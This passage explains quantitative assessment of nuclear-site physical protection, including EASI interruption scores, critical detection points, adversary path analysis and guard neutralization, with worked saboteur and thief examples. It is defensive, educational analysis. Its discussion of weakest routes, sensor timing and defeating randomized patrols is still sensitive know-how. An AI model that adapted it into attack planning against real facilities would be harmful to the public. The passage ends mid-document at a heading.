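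That share has no simple formula, so Bennett and Sasser approximate it with a logistic curve, which needs only one exponential:

P(R|A) ≈ e^(1.7μ/σ) ÷ (1 + e^(1.7μ/σ))

The formula gives 0.5 when the force's average response time equals the attacker's average remaining time. With the factor of 1.7, the result is always within about 0.01 of the true value, which is far more accurate than most of the inputs.

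The final step adds up the sensors. A later sensor matters only if no earlier one has raised an alarm, so the analyst multiplies its contribution by the chance that all the earlier ones failed. For three sensors:

P(I) = P(A₁)P(R|A₁) + [1 − P(A₁)]P(A₂)P(R|A₂) + [1 − P(A₁)][1 − P(A₂)]P(A₃)P(R|A₃)

### The saboteur of 1978

In Bennett and Sasser's main example, a saboteur gets through a fence, crosses open ground covered by a camera, and goes through two locked doors to reach a vital component. Each door has a sensor that reacts once he is through. P(C) is 0.9, and the response force takes 4 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16 minutes.

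| Task | Mean time (min) | Standard deviation | Sensor at the start of the task | Minutes left at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get through the fence | 2.0 | 0.5 | None | 10.6 |
| Cross the first half of the open ground | 1.0 | 0.2 | None | 8.6 |
| Cross the second half | 1.0 | 0.2 | Camera, P(D) 0.3 | 7.6 |
| Get through the outer door | 3.0 | 0.3 | None | 6.6 |
| Go along the corridor | 0.5 | 0.1 | Outer-door sensor, P(D) 0.97 | 3.6 |
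| Get through the inner door | 3.0 | 0.3 | None | 3.1 |
| Reach the component and finish | 0.1 | 0.02 | Inner-door sensor, P(D) 0.97 | 0.1 |

When the camera raises an alarm, the saboteur has 7.6 minutes of work left and the force needs 4, so the average margin is 3.6 minutes. The variances of the remaining tasks and the response time add up to 0.256, which makes σ about 0.51 minutes. The margin is seven times that, so the force is practically certain to arrive in time. But the camera contributes only 0.27, because the chance of an alarm is 0.3 × 0.9.

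The outer-door sensor almost always detects him, and its chance of raising an alarm is 0.97 × 0.9, or 0.873. By then he has only 3.6 minutes of work left. The average margin is −0.4 minutes and σ is about 0.355, so μ/σ is −1.13 and the formula gives the response force a 0.128 chance of arriving in time. The chance of both an alarm and a timely arrival is 0.873 × 0.128, or 0.112. The sensor matters only in the 73 percent of attacks in which the camera has not raised an alarm, so it adds 0.73 × 0.112, or 0.082.

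The inner-door sensor is just as good, but it contributes nothing because it reacts only six seconds before the saboteur finishes, and the response force is four minutes away.

P(I) is therefore 0.27 + 0.082, or 0.352. The site's two sensors detect 97 percent of intruders, but the saboteur still succeeds nearly two times in three because detection mostly comes too late.

### Which improvements help

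Bennett and Sasser tried a better camera and a faster response. The other results in this table come from changing the inputs to the same formula and treating each added minute as a fixed delay.

| Change | P(I) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.352 |
| One more minute to get through the fence | 0.352 |
| One more minute at the outer door, before its sensor reacts | 0.352 |
| Both door sensors perfect | 0.354 |
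| Camera P(D) raised from 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.751 |
| One more minute after the outer-door sensor reacts | 0.873 |
| Response in 2 minutes instead of 4 | 0.907 |
| Outer-door sensor reacts when the saboteur starts on the door | 0.907 |

Perfect door sensors would detect the last 3 percent of intruders, but still too late to interrupt them. The extra minute of delay at the fence doesn't help because it comes before any sensor. An extra minute at the outer door comes after the camera, but it adds little because anyone the camera detects is already almost certain to be interrupted.

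Placed after the outer-door sensor, the same minute of delay turns an average shortfall of 24 seconds into an average margin of 36 seconds, and the chance of arriving in time rises from 0.13 to 0.95. A response one minute faster would have the same effect and also give a probability of interruption of 0.873. A second minute would add only 0.034, because the force would already arrive in time for nearly every outer-door alarm.

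Making the outer-door sensor react earlier helps as much as halving the response time. The sensor would have to detect an attack on the door rather than the door opening, but it would not have to be more sensitive. The saboteur would then have 6.6 minutes of work left when the sensor reacted.

The value of one improvement depends on which others the site has already made. The better camera raises the probability of interruption by 0.40 when the response takes four minutes, but by only about 0.06 when it takes two. An operator who assesses each upgrade separately against the existing site and then buys the best two may be paying for the same benefit twice.

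The result of 0.907 is higher than P(C), which is only 0.9, because Bennett and Sasser's formula gives the site a new chance to communicate at each sensor. That is reasonable if communication fails because an operator misheard, but not if the radio is broken. Rivera and colleagues and JAEA give the site only one chance, at the first detection, so P(I) can never exceed P(C). Their version barely changes the original score, to 0.348, but it reduces the result for the two-minute response from 0.907 to 0.881. An analyst comparing two sites should check that both scores were calculated with the same version.

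Bennett and Sasser also score a theft, using the same camera, P(C) and average response time, and get a P(I) of 0.910. Most of the difference comes from the inner door, which takes the thief five minutes instead of three, rather than from his journey out. He has more than nine minutes of work left when the outer-door sensor reacts, and more than five of them come before he reaches the material.

Because sensor position matters so much, spending is a poor guide to performance. Ozkutuk and Chirayath priced the detection equipment in simulated versions of an invented research institute, multiplying suppliers' list prices by five to allow for nuclear-grade quality. One version cost about $19,000 and had a P(I) of 0.98. At about $28,000, P(I) could be 0.98 or as low as 0.6. The factor of five is a guess, but it applies equally to every version, so it doesn't explain the difference.

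### The critical detection point

The critical detection point is the last point on a path at which detection still leaves the response force enough time to arrive. For the 1978 saboteur, this is the camera, where he still needs 7.6 minutes to finish and the response force needs 4 minutes to arrive. At the outer-door sensor he needs only 3.6 more minutes, so the response force would arrive too late.

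The critical detection point allows a simpler score. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from an international training course, defines P(I) as the cumulative probability of detection up to and including that point. Detections up to that point count in full, and later ones do not count. The course taught this with a spreadsheet called VEASI, the "very-simplified" EASI, which has fixed times and no P(C). It used VEASI instead of EASI because VEASI was closer to the software written for the US Energy Department.

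This rule gives the saboteur a P(I) of 0.3, close to EASI's 0.352. The two methods differ much more when the timing is close. If the response took 3.7 minutes, the rule would still give 0.3, because the outer-door sensor would react six seconds too late. At 3.5 minutes, the critical detection point would move to the outer door and P(I) would rise to 0.98. EASI gives 0.51 and 0.66 for the same two response times. EASI's figures are more believable, because nothing about the site changes so sharply in twelve seconds. The simple rule is safe only if the analyst enters a response time that the guards can reliably beat, and the course teaches students to use a reliable time from the response plans.

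The 2011 Sandia exercise shows how much a small time margin can lower the score. A saboteur heads for plutonium in a reactor building, and the guards need an average of 146 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 44. The critical detection point comes as he reaches the building, with 164 seconds of work left. The probability of detecting him by then is about 0.81, which would be the score under the simple rule, but EASI gives 0.54. Guards called at that point have only 18 seconds to spare, and the combined standard deviation of their time and his is about 51 seconds, so they arrive too late in more than a third of cases.

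The exercise then improves the site in stages. Cutting the response time to 90 seconds moves the critical detection point to the building's vehicle doors and raises P(I) to 0.88. Adding two minutes of delay at the plutonium then moves that point to an inner door and raises P(I) to 0.99. Adding a vibration sensor to the inner fence leaves P(I) at 0.99, because the site already detects almost every intruder in time.

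An attacker who knows the site can also use the critical detection point. According to Rivera and colleagues, his best plan may be to avoid notice until he has passed it and then hurry. The analyst should therefore enter the values for stealth before that point and the values for speed after it. Because those values help determine where the point is, the analyst should rerun the calculation after each change until the point stops moving.

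### How good the delay times are

Sensors are cheap to test because the tests don't destroy them, but barrier tests are expensive. Rivera and colleagues at Sandia report that budgets and schedules often limit delay tests to six repetitions or fewer, and many to between one and three. When there are no tests, analysts may use expert opinion or results from smaller-scale versions.

Repeating a barrier test does not always make the results more useful, because testers get faster with practice, while a real attacker usually has one chance. The attacker may have rehearsed on a copy of the barrier, but analysts do not know how closely that copy resembles the real one. Older results are especially hard to use because the laboratories had no standard test protocol and seldom recorded how skilled the testers were.

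Analysts have usually dealt with this cautiously, by adding up a short time for each task. Sandia National Laboratories' *Risk Informed Timeline Development* (2022) still describes a total built from the fastest test times as the traditional approach. Somebody has actually achieved each of those times, but adding them together makes the total much more cautious than any single entry. Suppose a route has six equally variable tasks, and for each the analyst enters a time that only one attacker in ten would beat. If the times are independent and normally distributed, only about one attacker in 1,200 would beat the total.

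The size of the error also depends on how finely the analyst divides the work. In an example from Rivera and colleagues, an analyst could enter breaching a wall as one task or as six smaller ones. Six cautious time estimates can add up to much less than one cautious estimate for the whole job. Long, complicated attacks therefore look faster than they should, and a site may pay for guards to stop an attack that hardly anyone could carry out.

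Rivera and colleagues propose a Bayesian method instead, in which analysts start with a rough prior estimate of each task time and adjust it as test results come in. They tried it on real test data for seven barriers, covering 28 tasks. Most tasks had three to five test results, though some had one and others twelve.

| Method | Low (min) | Middle (min) | High (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional: average, plus or minus 50 percent | 27 | 54 | 81 |
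| Bayesian: median and range holding 95 percent of outcomes | 38 | 58 | 239 |

The traditional and Bayesian estimates have similar middle values, but the difference at the low end matters in practice. If the site detected the attackers at once and its guards took 35 minutes to respond, the attackers would finish eight minutes before the guards arrived under the traditional low estimate. Under the Bayesian estimate, the guards would arrive in time in more than 97 percent of attacks.

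The second answer, which an operator would prefer, needs careful interpretation. The testers' skill is mostly unknown, so the range mixes experts with ordinary people, whereas a design basis threat may specify experts. The high value of nearly four hours also partly reflects how little data there was, and doesn't mean that trained attackers would often take that long. One barrier accounts for about 70 percent of the median time and most of the uncertainty, so a few more tests of that barrier would help more than any refinement of the statistics.

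Expert opinion can't easily replace tests. In the 2022 Sandia work, two individual experts and one group estimated the times and chances of success for the tasks in a sample attack. Their estimates varied so widely that Sandia had low confidence in the numerical results. The presentation suggests bringing the experts together to explain their reasoning. This may help, but people who discuss their estimates can also agree on a wrong one.

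The bell curve allows a small chance that a task takes negative time. It also treats finishing early and finishing late by the same amount as equally likely, although a stuck tool can delay an attacker far more than luck can speed him up. Rivera and colleagues avoided both problems by using a skewed curve, the lognormal. They also noted that nobody had published guidance on which curve to choose or shown how much a better one would improve the results.

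### Putting a range on the score

EASI allows for variation in times but treats P(D) and P(C) as exact, and it produces a single P(I) with no margin of error. JAEA replaced the exact values with distributions. It derived P(D) from the sensor's signal strength, the background noise and the threshold at which the sensor reacts, and it varied P(C) to reflect human error. It then ran 5,000 trials of an attack past ten barriers at a hypothetical site, drawing new values each time. The trials produced a spread of values for P(I), from which a regulator can see how often P(I) would fall below a required value.

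Ozkutuk and Chirayath did the same with 100,000 simulations for each kind of attacker. P(I) was 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.06, against an intruder who knew the layout, the defences and the critical detection point. They tried three distributions for P(D), and the choice made little difference.

Setiawan's master's thesis at Texas A&M University, *Adversary Path Analysis of a Physical Protection Design Using a Stochastic Approach*, found in simulations that P(I) rises linearly with P(D) but not with delay time. Bennett and Sasser's formula explains both results. P(D) enters the formula only as a multiplier, while an extra minute of delay raises P(I) a great deal when the timing is close and hardly at all otherwise.

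If the P(D) of a single sensor varies evenly around its average, the average P(I) therefore stays the same. *The development of EASI-based multi-path analysis code for nuclear security system* (Andiwijayakusuma, Setiadipura and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless warns that such variation can lower P(I) significantly. The warning is sound because the sensors at any one site may be at the bottom of the range, which would put that site's P(I) below the average.

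These ranges are only as reliable as the distributions that analysts enter. The 0.06 covers only the variation that Ozkutuk and Chirayath assumed, and it would be just as small if a manufacturer had exaggerated every P(D).

The spread of the response time usually gets too little attention. Bennett and Sasser give the guards a mean response time of four minutes with a standard deviation of about ten seconds, which is unusually small. Ozkutuk and Chirayath put the standard deviation at 30 percent of the mean, based on Sandia tests, and the 2011 exercise uses the same proportion. With that spread, the original site's P(I) rises from 0.35 to 0.50, but the increase is not reassuring. When the outer-door sensor detects the adversary, the guards still arrive too late on average, and the wider spread only makes them more likely to arrive in time by chance.

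With the larger spread, the better camera gives 0.80 and the extra minute after the outer-door sensor gives 0.71, whereas the extra minute scored much higher than the camera when the guards were punctual. An operator choosing between a camera and a stronger inner door would therefore need to know how much the guards' response time varies, and can find out only by holding enough drills. A two-minute response with the same proportional spread still gives 0.90, so it is the safest of the three choices if the site can manage it.

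### What P(I) leaves out

Bennett and Sasser treat task times as independent, but a skilled team is likely to be quick at every door, and a tired or badly equipped one slow at all of them. Shared variations don't cancel out over a long route the way independent ones partly do. If the saboteur's task times all rose and fell together, his P(I) would increase from 0.352 to 0.385, and P(I) with the extra minute would fall from 0.873 to 0.848. The effect is small here because one door accounts for most of the time after the outer-door sensor, but it could be large on a route like the one with 28 tasks.

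Stress can also link the task times. Rivera and colleagues discuss noise, poor light, heavy loads and time pressure, all of which may slow an attacker throughout the route. They suggest that doubling a task time is justified, citing studies of operators in simulated reactor emergencies. But the rule they draw on doubles the error rate, which does not necessarily double the time a task takes.

In EASI, the attacker also completes every task eventually. In reality, a tool may break or a collapsed wall may block the way. Rivera and colleagues add a chance of unrecoverable failure to each task. Even with a 99 percent chance of completing each of 28 tasks, an attacker would complete them all only about 75 percent of the time. Leaving out these failures makes the site look weaker than it is, which is the safer direction for an error. But analysts who rank attacks by speed alone may defend against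 the fastest attack when a slower, more reliable one is more likely to succeed.

P(I) is only the probability that the guards arrive in time. Bennett and Sasser assume that the first guards to arrive can delay the attacker until others come, and they leave the size of the force to other methods. If the guards arrive in time in 90 percent of attacks but win only half of the fights that follow, the site stops 45 percent of attacks.

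## Finding the weakest route through a site

EASI scores only the route the analyst enters, so a poor choice can produce a high P(I) for a route no competent attacker would take. Analysts therefore list the routes to each target and look for the one with the lowest P(I), which the IAEA calls the most vulnerable path. That path's score becomes the site's score, and if it is too low, the IAEA considers the design inadequate, however well the site defends its other routes.

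### Deciding what the attacker wants to reach

Analysts begin by identifying the targets, where an adversary's route would end. For theft, they mostly need to find out which places hold nuclear material and how sensitive it is. For sabotage, the IAEA has operators work out which places hold enough radioactive material to cause unacceptable harm, and which equipment and computer controls a saboteur could use to cause a release. Operators repeat the work if the threat changes, if the state redefines unacceptable harm, or if the site's inventory changes substantially.

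Operators of American reactors group equipment into target sets, the combinations whose joint loss would probably cause serious damage. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps that draw water from one tank, and either pump is enough on its own. Its target sets are the tank alone and the two pumps together. If the staff could connect another water supply in time, a saboteur who wrecked the tank would also have to stop them, so the first set would include both the tank and the staff's action. The guidance announced in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Target Set Identification and Development for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) allows operators to count such actions.

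Guards don't have to protect every item, because a saboteur must complete a whole set. If they keep him away from the tank and one of the pumps, they have protected the reactor. Analysts call the search for such a group of places vital area identification. *Vulnerability Assessments*, a British guide by the National Nuclear Laboratory and Global Nuclear Security Partners, warns against confusing this search with the vulnerability assessment, which looks for weaknesses in the defences around those places.

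American rules use both ideas. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, vital equipment must normally be behind at least two physical barriers. The control room, the spent fuel pool and the central alarm station also count as vital areas. The NRC also uses target sets to judge mock attacks. According to the Congressional Research Service (2012), the simulated destruction of a complete set indicates inadequate protection.

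A mistake at this stage carries through to every later calculation. If both pumps depend on one power cable, the cable is a third target set, but analysts who miss the connection will not score the routes to it. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore requires operators to document how they identified their target sets, consider cyberattacks, account for equipment outside the protected areas, and check whether changes to the plant alter the sets. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well operators do this because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission restricts its guide on the subject to official use, according to its list of guides, *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*.

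The NRC proposed in 2026 to exempt sites that have no target sets attackers could destroy, but the idea of an achievable target is older. *Glossary of Security Terms for Nuclear Power Reactors* (Roundtree and Chalk, 2017) defines an "achievable target element" as one within the capabilities of the DBT. The NRC's proposal would add a definition of "target set" to the rules. It would also let an operator count detection, guards or staff action when showing that a site has no achievable target sets. The operator would then have to keep a security programme, but could limit it to making sure those measures worked when needed. The NRC has also asked whether reactors still need the term "vital areas", since their defences now centre on target sets that may or may not contain vital equipment.

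### Drawing the routes and counting them

An adversary sequence diagram shows a site as a stack of areas, with the outside at the top and the target at the bottom. Between adjacent areas, the analyst draws every way through the layer that separates them, such as a gate, fence, door or wall. A route is any line from top to bottom that uses one way through each layer.

The analyst counts the routes by multiplying the number of ways through each layer. The IAEA's example has a gate and a fence on the outside, then two doors and two walls, which makes eight routes. A thief also has to get out, and he needn't leave the way he came, so the same site could have 64 routes for theft. A site with six layers and five ways through each has 15,625 routes in, and about 244 million combinations of entry and exit routes.

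Ozkutuk and Chirayath require at least four pieces of information for each way through a layer: the probability of detection, the delay, the type of delay, and whether detection comes at the beginning, middle or end of the layer. If an analyst enters a sensor as reacting when an intruder starts on a door, but it reacts only as the door opens, the analyst will overestimate how much time the guards have to respond.

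The attacker's choice of tactics further multiplies the number of routes. The IAEA has analysts consider force, stealth and deceit, because someone with a convincing story might quickly get through a gate that would be slow to break through. Each tactic needs its own detection probability and time. If all three were possible at every point in the IAEA's example, its eight routes would become 72.

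Real buildings don't always divide into neat layers. In the 2011 training exercise from Sandia National Laboratories, one set of vehicle doors opens directly into the reactor hall, a shortcut Sandia calls a "jump". The other route goes through a staff entrance and then another door. The attacker has a 0.80 chance of being noticed at the vehicle doors and a combined 0.84 chance on the other route, so the vehicle doors are the weakest path in the model. Few sites test their sensors often enough to tell 0.80 from 0.84, so an analyst should treat two routes this close as equally weak.

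Each target needs its own diagram. In Sandia's exercise, the saboteur's route through those vehicle doors had a P(I) of 0.54. The weakest route for a thief who wanted fresh reactor fuel used the same doors but had a P(I) of 0.99. Once through them, the saboteur had 104 seconds of work left, while the thief had 459 because he still had to break into a vault, take the fuel and escape. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Guide* (2013) likewise maps the routes to each of two target sets separately at its example plant.

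### How the search works

An analyst can find the weakest route through a site without scoring every route. The modelled attacker crosses each layer where detection is least likely until he reaches the critical detection point, and then takes the fastest way through each remaining layer.

The analyst starts at the target and works backwards, adding up the shortest time an attacker needs to get through each layer until the total exceeds the response time. The attacker takes the fastest route through these layers and the route least likely to be detected through the layers further out. The analyst has to check each barrier separately in the layer where the total passes the response time, because an alarm there may come in time if the attacker breaches a slow wall but too late if he goes through a quick door.

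An invented site with four routes shows how this works. An attacker enters over a fence, where P(D) is 0.5, or through a gate, where it is 0.8. Either takes 1 minute. He then goes through a door, with P(D) 0.9 and a delay of 1.5 minutes, or a wall, with P(D) 0.3 and a delay of 3 minutes. Finally, he spends 3 minutes getting through a vault and 1 minute on the sabotage. Any detection happens as he starts on a barrier, communication never fails, and the guards take exactly 5 minutes to arrive.

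An alarm at the vault is too late because the attacker has four minutes of work left when he reaches it. An alarm at the door, with 5.5 minutes left, or at the wall, with seven, is in time. Only the sensor where he enters and the one at the door or wall therefore count. On the route over the fence and through the wall, he has a 0.5 chance of getting past the first sensor unnoticed and a 0.7 chance of getting past the second. The chance that both miss him is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so P(I) is 0.65.

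| Route | As built | Gate sensor raised to 0.9 | Fence sensor raised to 0.9 | Wall sensor raised to 0.9 | Guards take 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence and wall | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Fence and door | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Gate and wall | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Gate and door | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| **Site's score** | **0.65** | **0.65** | **0.86** | **0.95** | **0.50** |

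Going through the door takes half as long as going through the wall, but an attacker who chose the door would face a P(I) of 0.95. The time saved wouldn't help him, because the guards would still arrive in time if the door sensor detected him.

That changes if the response time rises to six minutes. When the door alarm sounds, the attacker has only 5.5 minutes of work left, so the response would arrive half a minute too late, and the fence sensor is the only useful one on that route. The attacker switches from the wall to the door, and P(I) falls to 0.5. The barriers and sensors are the same as before, and an operator who checked only the wall route would still find a P(I) of 0.65.

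### Upgrades that only move the attacker

A better gate sensor would not improve this site's score, because the attacker's best route does not use the gate. A better fence sensor would improve it, but only until another route became easier for him. Even a perfect fence sensor would raise the score only to 0.86, because he would then go through the gate and the wall.

The wall sensor is the best purchase of the three, but only up to a P(D) of 0.9. At that point the wall is as well watched as the door, and if the sensor improves further, the attacker will take the door route, where the overall probability of detection is 0.95. To raise detection above 0.95, the operator would have to improve the fence, which both of the weakest routes share.

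In practice, balanced protection means that an operator compares whole routes, including the time that guards need, and spends money on the weakest one. Matching the sensors isn't enough. With the better wall sensor installed, the sensors at the door and the wall each detect nine attackers in ten. But if the guards take six minutes, the route over the fence and through the wall scores 0.95, while the one through the door still scores 0.5.

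Delay close to the target is harder to avoid, because every route passes through it. If the guards take six minutes, adding a minute of delay at the vault would make an alarm at the door useful again and restore the site's score to 0.65, or to 0.95 with the better wall sensor. The extra minute changes nothing if the guards take five minutes, but an operator who isn't sure of the response time might still want it in case they take longer.

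Balance can also save money. The gate sensor in the example could be as poor as the fence sensor, with a P(D) of 0.5, without lowering the site's score. But removing every such surplus would be a mistake, because the inputs are uncertain. Suppose ten routes all have a calculated P(I) of 0.95, and each figure has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the true P(I) of the weakest route will be about 0.90 on average, and a well-informed attacker will use that route. Real routes share fences and guards, which makes the errors less independent and the effect smaller. But a site that has trimmed every route to just above the required score probably has some routes below it.

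P(I) alone also does not show whether detection on a route depends on a single layer. A route with one excellent sensor placed early enough for guards to respond can have the same P(I) as a route with two moderate ones, but a single fault can leave the first route without a useful alarm. The IAEA therefore has analysts count the layers that give a useful alarm on each route, as well as calculate P(I). In the example, the fence-and-door route has only one such layer when the response takes six minutes.

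### From listing routes to simulating attackers

When a site has hundreds or millions of routes, analysts need software to find the weakest. The US Energy Department's software catalogue lists the Adversary Sequence Interruption Model (1985), Path ANalysis (2007) and Systematic Analysis of Vulnerability to Intrusion. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption*, or MP VEASI, is a training tool that finds the routes with the lowest P(I) in an adversary sequence diagram, so analysts don't have to guess the weakest route before scoring it, as they did with EASI. They still have to draw the diagram and supply its numbers.

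Ozkutuk and Chirayath's 2023 program simulates attackers instead. It builds a route through the diagram for each simulated attack and finds that route's critical detection point, rather than fixing the point at one layer for the whole site. In the invented example, if the guards took six minutes and an analyst fixed the point at the second layer, he would count the door alarm even though it comes too late, and give the fence-and-door route 0.95 instead of 0.5.

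The study tested five kinds of attacker on a fictional research institute. One chose its route at random, one rushed without regard for sensors, one avoided sensors without regard for delay, one combined speed and stealth, and one was fully informed.

| Attacker | Average P(I) |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.86 |
| Rushing | 0.86 |
| Covert | 0.85 |
| Combining speed and stealth | 0.85 |
| Fully informed | 0.83 |

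Full knowledge of the site lowered P(I) by only 0.03, less than the variation between simulated attacks of the same kind. This suggests that the institute's routes are fairly balanced. In the four-route example, an attacker who picked a route at random would also face an average P(I) of 0.86, but one who knew the site would face 0.65. Knowledge helps an attacker more when a site is less balanced, so the gap between the two P(I) values is a useful measure of balance.

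Random simulation is better at showing how scores vary than at finding the worst route in a large diagram. For the site with 244 million combinations, 100,000 random attacks would try fewer than one in 2,000 of them. The backward search covers them all, but it gives one figure with no range. An analyst could use the search to find the weakest routes and then simulate attacks along them.

A machine learning program can search for the weakest route by trial and error, attacking a simulated site many times and favouring the choices that worked. This could help with open ground, where an attacker can walk in any direction and a diagram can't show every route. But the best route the program finds may not be the site's weakest. A badly trained program will make the site look stronger than it is, so analysts should first test it on a small diagram whose weakest route they already know.

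### How much the attacker really knows

Path analysis assumes that the attacker knows every sensor, barrier and response time, and chooses the best route. Real attackers rarely know that much, as al-Qaeda's mistake about airspace showed, so an operator could reasonably object to paying for defenses against an attacker with perfect knowledge.

The assumption is still well justified because, on the routes in the diagram, no attacker can do better than one who picks the weakest. The site's score is therefore a minimum that also holds for attackers who are ignorant, mistaken or unlucky, and the analyst doesn't have to estimate what an attacker knows. That estimate could go out of date overnight if an insider talked or a contractor published a floor plan. The National Nuclear Laboratory and Global Nuclear Security Partners advise assessors to search public sources to see how much an attacker could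 learn.

How much the assumption matters depends on the site. At Ozkutuk and Chirayath's institute it changes the score by 0.03, which hardly affects any decision. In the four-route example it changes the score by 0.21, but the remedy is a better sensor on one wall. The assumption matters more when the weakest route is very hard to discover and very expensive to fix. An operator might then reasonably argue for spending the money elsewhere first.

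But the floor applies only to P(I). The route where guards are least likely to arrive in time may not be the one where attackers are most likely to win. Suppose the guards would win 90 percent of fights on the fence-and-wall route but only 60 percent on the gate-and-wall route, where attackers have better cover. The site would stop 59 percent of attacks on the first route and 52 percent on the second, even though the second has the higher P(I). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide maps routes that give attackers a tactical advantage as well as the shortest ones. The IAEA also warns that a site may do worse in scenarios that look easier, and recommends testing a range of scenarios.

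A single path through a diagram also poorly represents attackers who split up, which the American DBT allows. If a target set consists of two pumps in separate buildings, two teams can attack both at once and finish sooner than one team visiting them in turn. But splitting up also creates more chances for detection. If each team independently has a 65 percent chance of setting off a timely alarm, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will. The analyst has to score both plans, because either could be better for the attackers.

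### Routes missing from the diagram

The most serious weakness of path analysis is that it covers only the routes the analyst drew. Suppose the operator of the four-route site has installed the better wall sensor, and the site now scores 0.95. If the building also has a forgotten hatch with no sensor, and opening it takes as long as breaking through the door, an attacker who climbs the fence and uses the hatch faces a P(I) of only 0.5. The software will still report 0.95, because it calculates correctly from a set of routes that omits the hatch.

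Omitting a route from the diagram can make a site look better protected than it is, but never worse, because adding a route can never raise the minimum score. The site's score is therefore based on a cautious assumption that the attacker will take the weakest route shown, and an optimistic one that the analyst has included every route.

Careful fieldwork is the best way to avoid missing a route. The IAEA asks designers to collect details of walls, ceilings, floors, doors, windows and ventilation, and of connections between buildings above and below ground. For an existing site, they also need as-built drawings, which they can check by walking through it. The National Nuclear Laboratory and Global Nuclear Security Partners also tell assessors to inspect the site on foot. They recommend a team with several kinds of expertise and a review by people who did not take part in the assessment, since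 someone who works at a site every day may no longer notice an unusual way in.

Their guide also warns against assuming that attackers will be rational or obey safety rules. Analysts who assume this may leave out a route because no sensible person would take it. An attacker willing to die may accept a level of radiation, or a fall, that would rule the route out for the site's own staff. On routes already in the diagram, irrational attackers can only do worse than the perfect planner.

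A complete diagram can also be right for only part of the day. The IAEA asks designers to consider maintenance, shutdowns and emergencies, and says attack scenarios should cover whether a vault is open or closed. If the vault in the example is open during working hours, the attacker saves three minutes and no alarm on any of the four routes gives the guards enough time, so P(I) falls to zero. People working nearby might well notice him sooner, but the analyst has to include them in the daytime diagram and estimate how likely they are to raise the alarm.

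### Whether patrols should be unpredictable

Path analysis treats defences as fixed, so the attacker can study them and choose the weakest route. Game theory suggests that the defender can reduce this advantage by making its own choice at random.

Suppose the fence in the original example has a north and a south stretch, each with a P(D) of 0.5, and a guard can raise this to 0.9 on whichever stretch he patrols. If he always patrols the north, an informed attacker will cross in the south and the site's score will stay at 0.65. If the guard tosses a coin every night to decide where to patrol, and the attacker has to choose a stretch without knowing the result, both stretches have an average P(D) of 0.7. The fence-and-wall route then scores 0.79 without any new staff or equipment.

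The guard shouldn't always divide his time equally. If the south stretch had a better sensor, with a P(D) of 0.7, he should patrol the north two nights in three. Both stretches would then have an average P(D) of 0.77, whereas choosing by coin toss each night would leave the north at 0.7. This is again balanced protection, achieved through the patrol schedule instead of equipment.

When two stretches of fence lead to the same place, the defender needs to assume only that the attacker prefers the one where he is less likely to be caught. The objection that nobody knows what terrorists value is therefore much weaker when applied to comparing routes than to comparing targets.

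The benefit of randomizing the patrol depends on the attacker committing himself before he knows where the guard is. If he can watch from outside and cross once the guard has gone the other way, or if an insider tells him the schedule, P(I) returns to 0.65. The operator would have to make the random choice late, tell few people, and hide the patrol from outside view, which is difficult along a fence.

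Averages also pose a regulatory problem. The coin toss gives 0.79 over many nights, but on any one night the fence-and-wall route scores 0.93 on the patrolled stretch and 0.65 on the other. American rules require reactor operators to maintain their ability to stop the DBT attackers "at all times". Defences that are adequate only where the guard happens to be could hardly meet that standard, so random patrols should only add to fixed defences that already do.

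Patrols may also slow the response. If sending a guard along the fence meant the team took six minutes to assemble instead of five, the fence-and-door route would again depend on the fence sensor alone, and the site's score would be 0.70 instead of 0.79. That is still better than the original 0.65, but most of the gain would be lost. An operator should time the response with guards out on patrol before changing the schedule.

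## Testing whether the guards would win

P(I) leaves out whether the guards would win, so analysts also estimate the probability of neutralization, P(N), which is the chance that the response force stops the attackers once it has reached them. At Sandia, Gordon and Wyss (2005), in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*, multiplied it by P(I) to get system effectiveness, the chance that the site defeats the attack:

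P(E) = P(I) × P(N)

With a P(I) of 0.9 and a P(N) of 0.6, P(E) is 0.54. Better sensors that raised P(I) to 0.99 would increase P(E) only to 0.59, while enough extra guards or training to raise P(N) to 0.8 would increase it to 0.72.

P(N) is harder to estimate than P(I), and analysts sometimes leave it out. Gordon and Wyss set it to 1 throughout because they were studying attackers who first hack into a site's sensors and locks, so their P(E) equals P(I). This is fine for comparing methods, but to interpret a P(E) of 0.9 for a real site, a reader needs to know how P(N) was obtained.

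### Ways of estimating P(N)

The easiest way to judge whether the guards would win is to ask people who have commanded guards or soldiers. They can answer in an afternoon, but their answers are hard to check, and Sandia's experts disagreed widely even about how long it takes to get past a barrier.

In a tabletop exercise, players move both sides around a map or model of the site and argue about what would happen at each step. This is a good way to find mistakes in a plan, such as a door left uncovered because two guards each expect the other to cover it, but it can't test how accurately guards would shoot when frightened.

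A combat simulation runs the fight many times on a computer and counts the wins. In a very simple invented model, everyone is equally skilled and equally exposed, so the chance that the next casualty is an attacker equals the guards' share of the people still fighting. The fight continues until one side has nobody left. Against three attackers, the guards' chances are:

| Guards | P(N) |
|---|---|
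| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 6, all together | 0.96 |
| 6, in two groups of three, the second arriving after the first fight is over | 0.84 |

The last two rows have the same six guards with the same skills, so response time affects P(N) as well as P(I). An analyst who bases P(I) on the arrival of the first three guards can't use the P(N) for all six. With a P(I) of 0.9, that mistake would give a P(E) of 0.86 instead of 0.76.

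Serious simulations also model cover, weapons, training and the layout of the buildings. Mock attacks are one of the few realistic sources of numbers for these factors. In a force-on-force exercise, real guards defend their own site against a trained team, which tests their radios, keys, positions and judgement together. These exercises are expensive, so a site can afford only a few.

### Inside an NRC inspection

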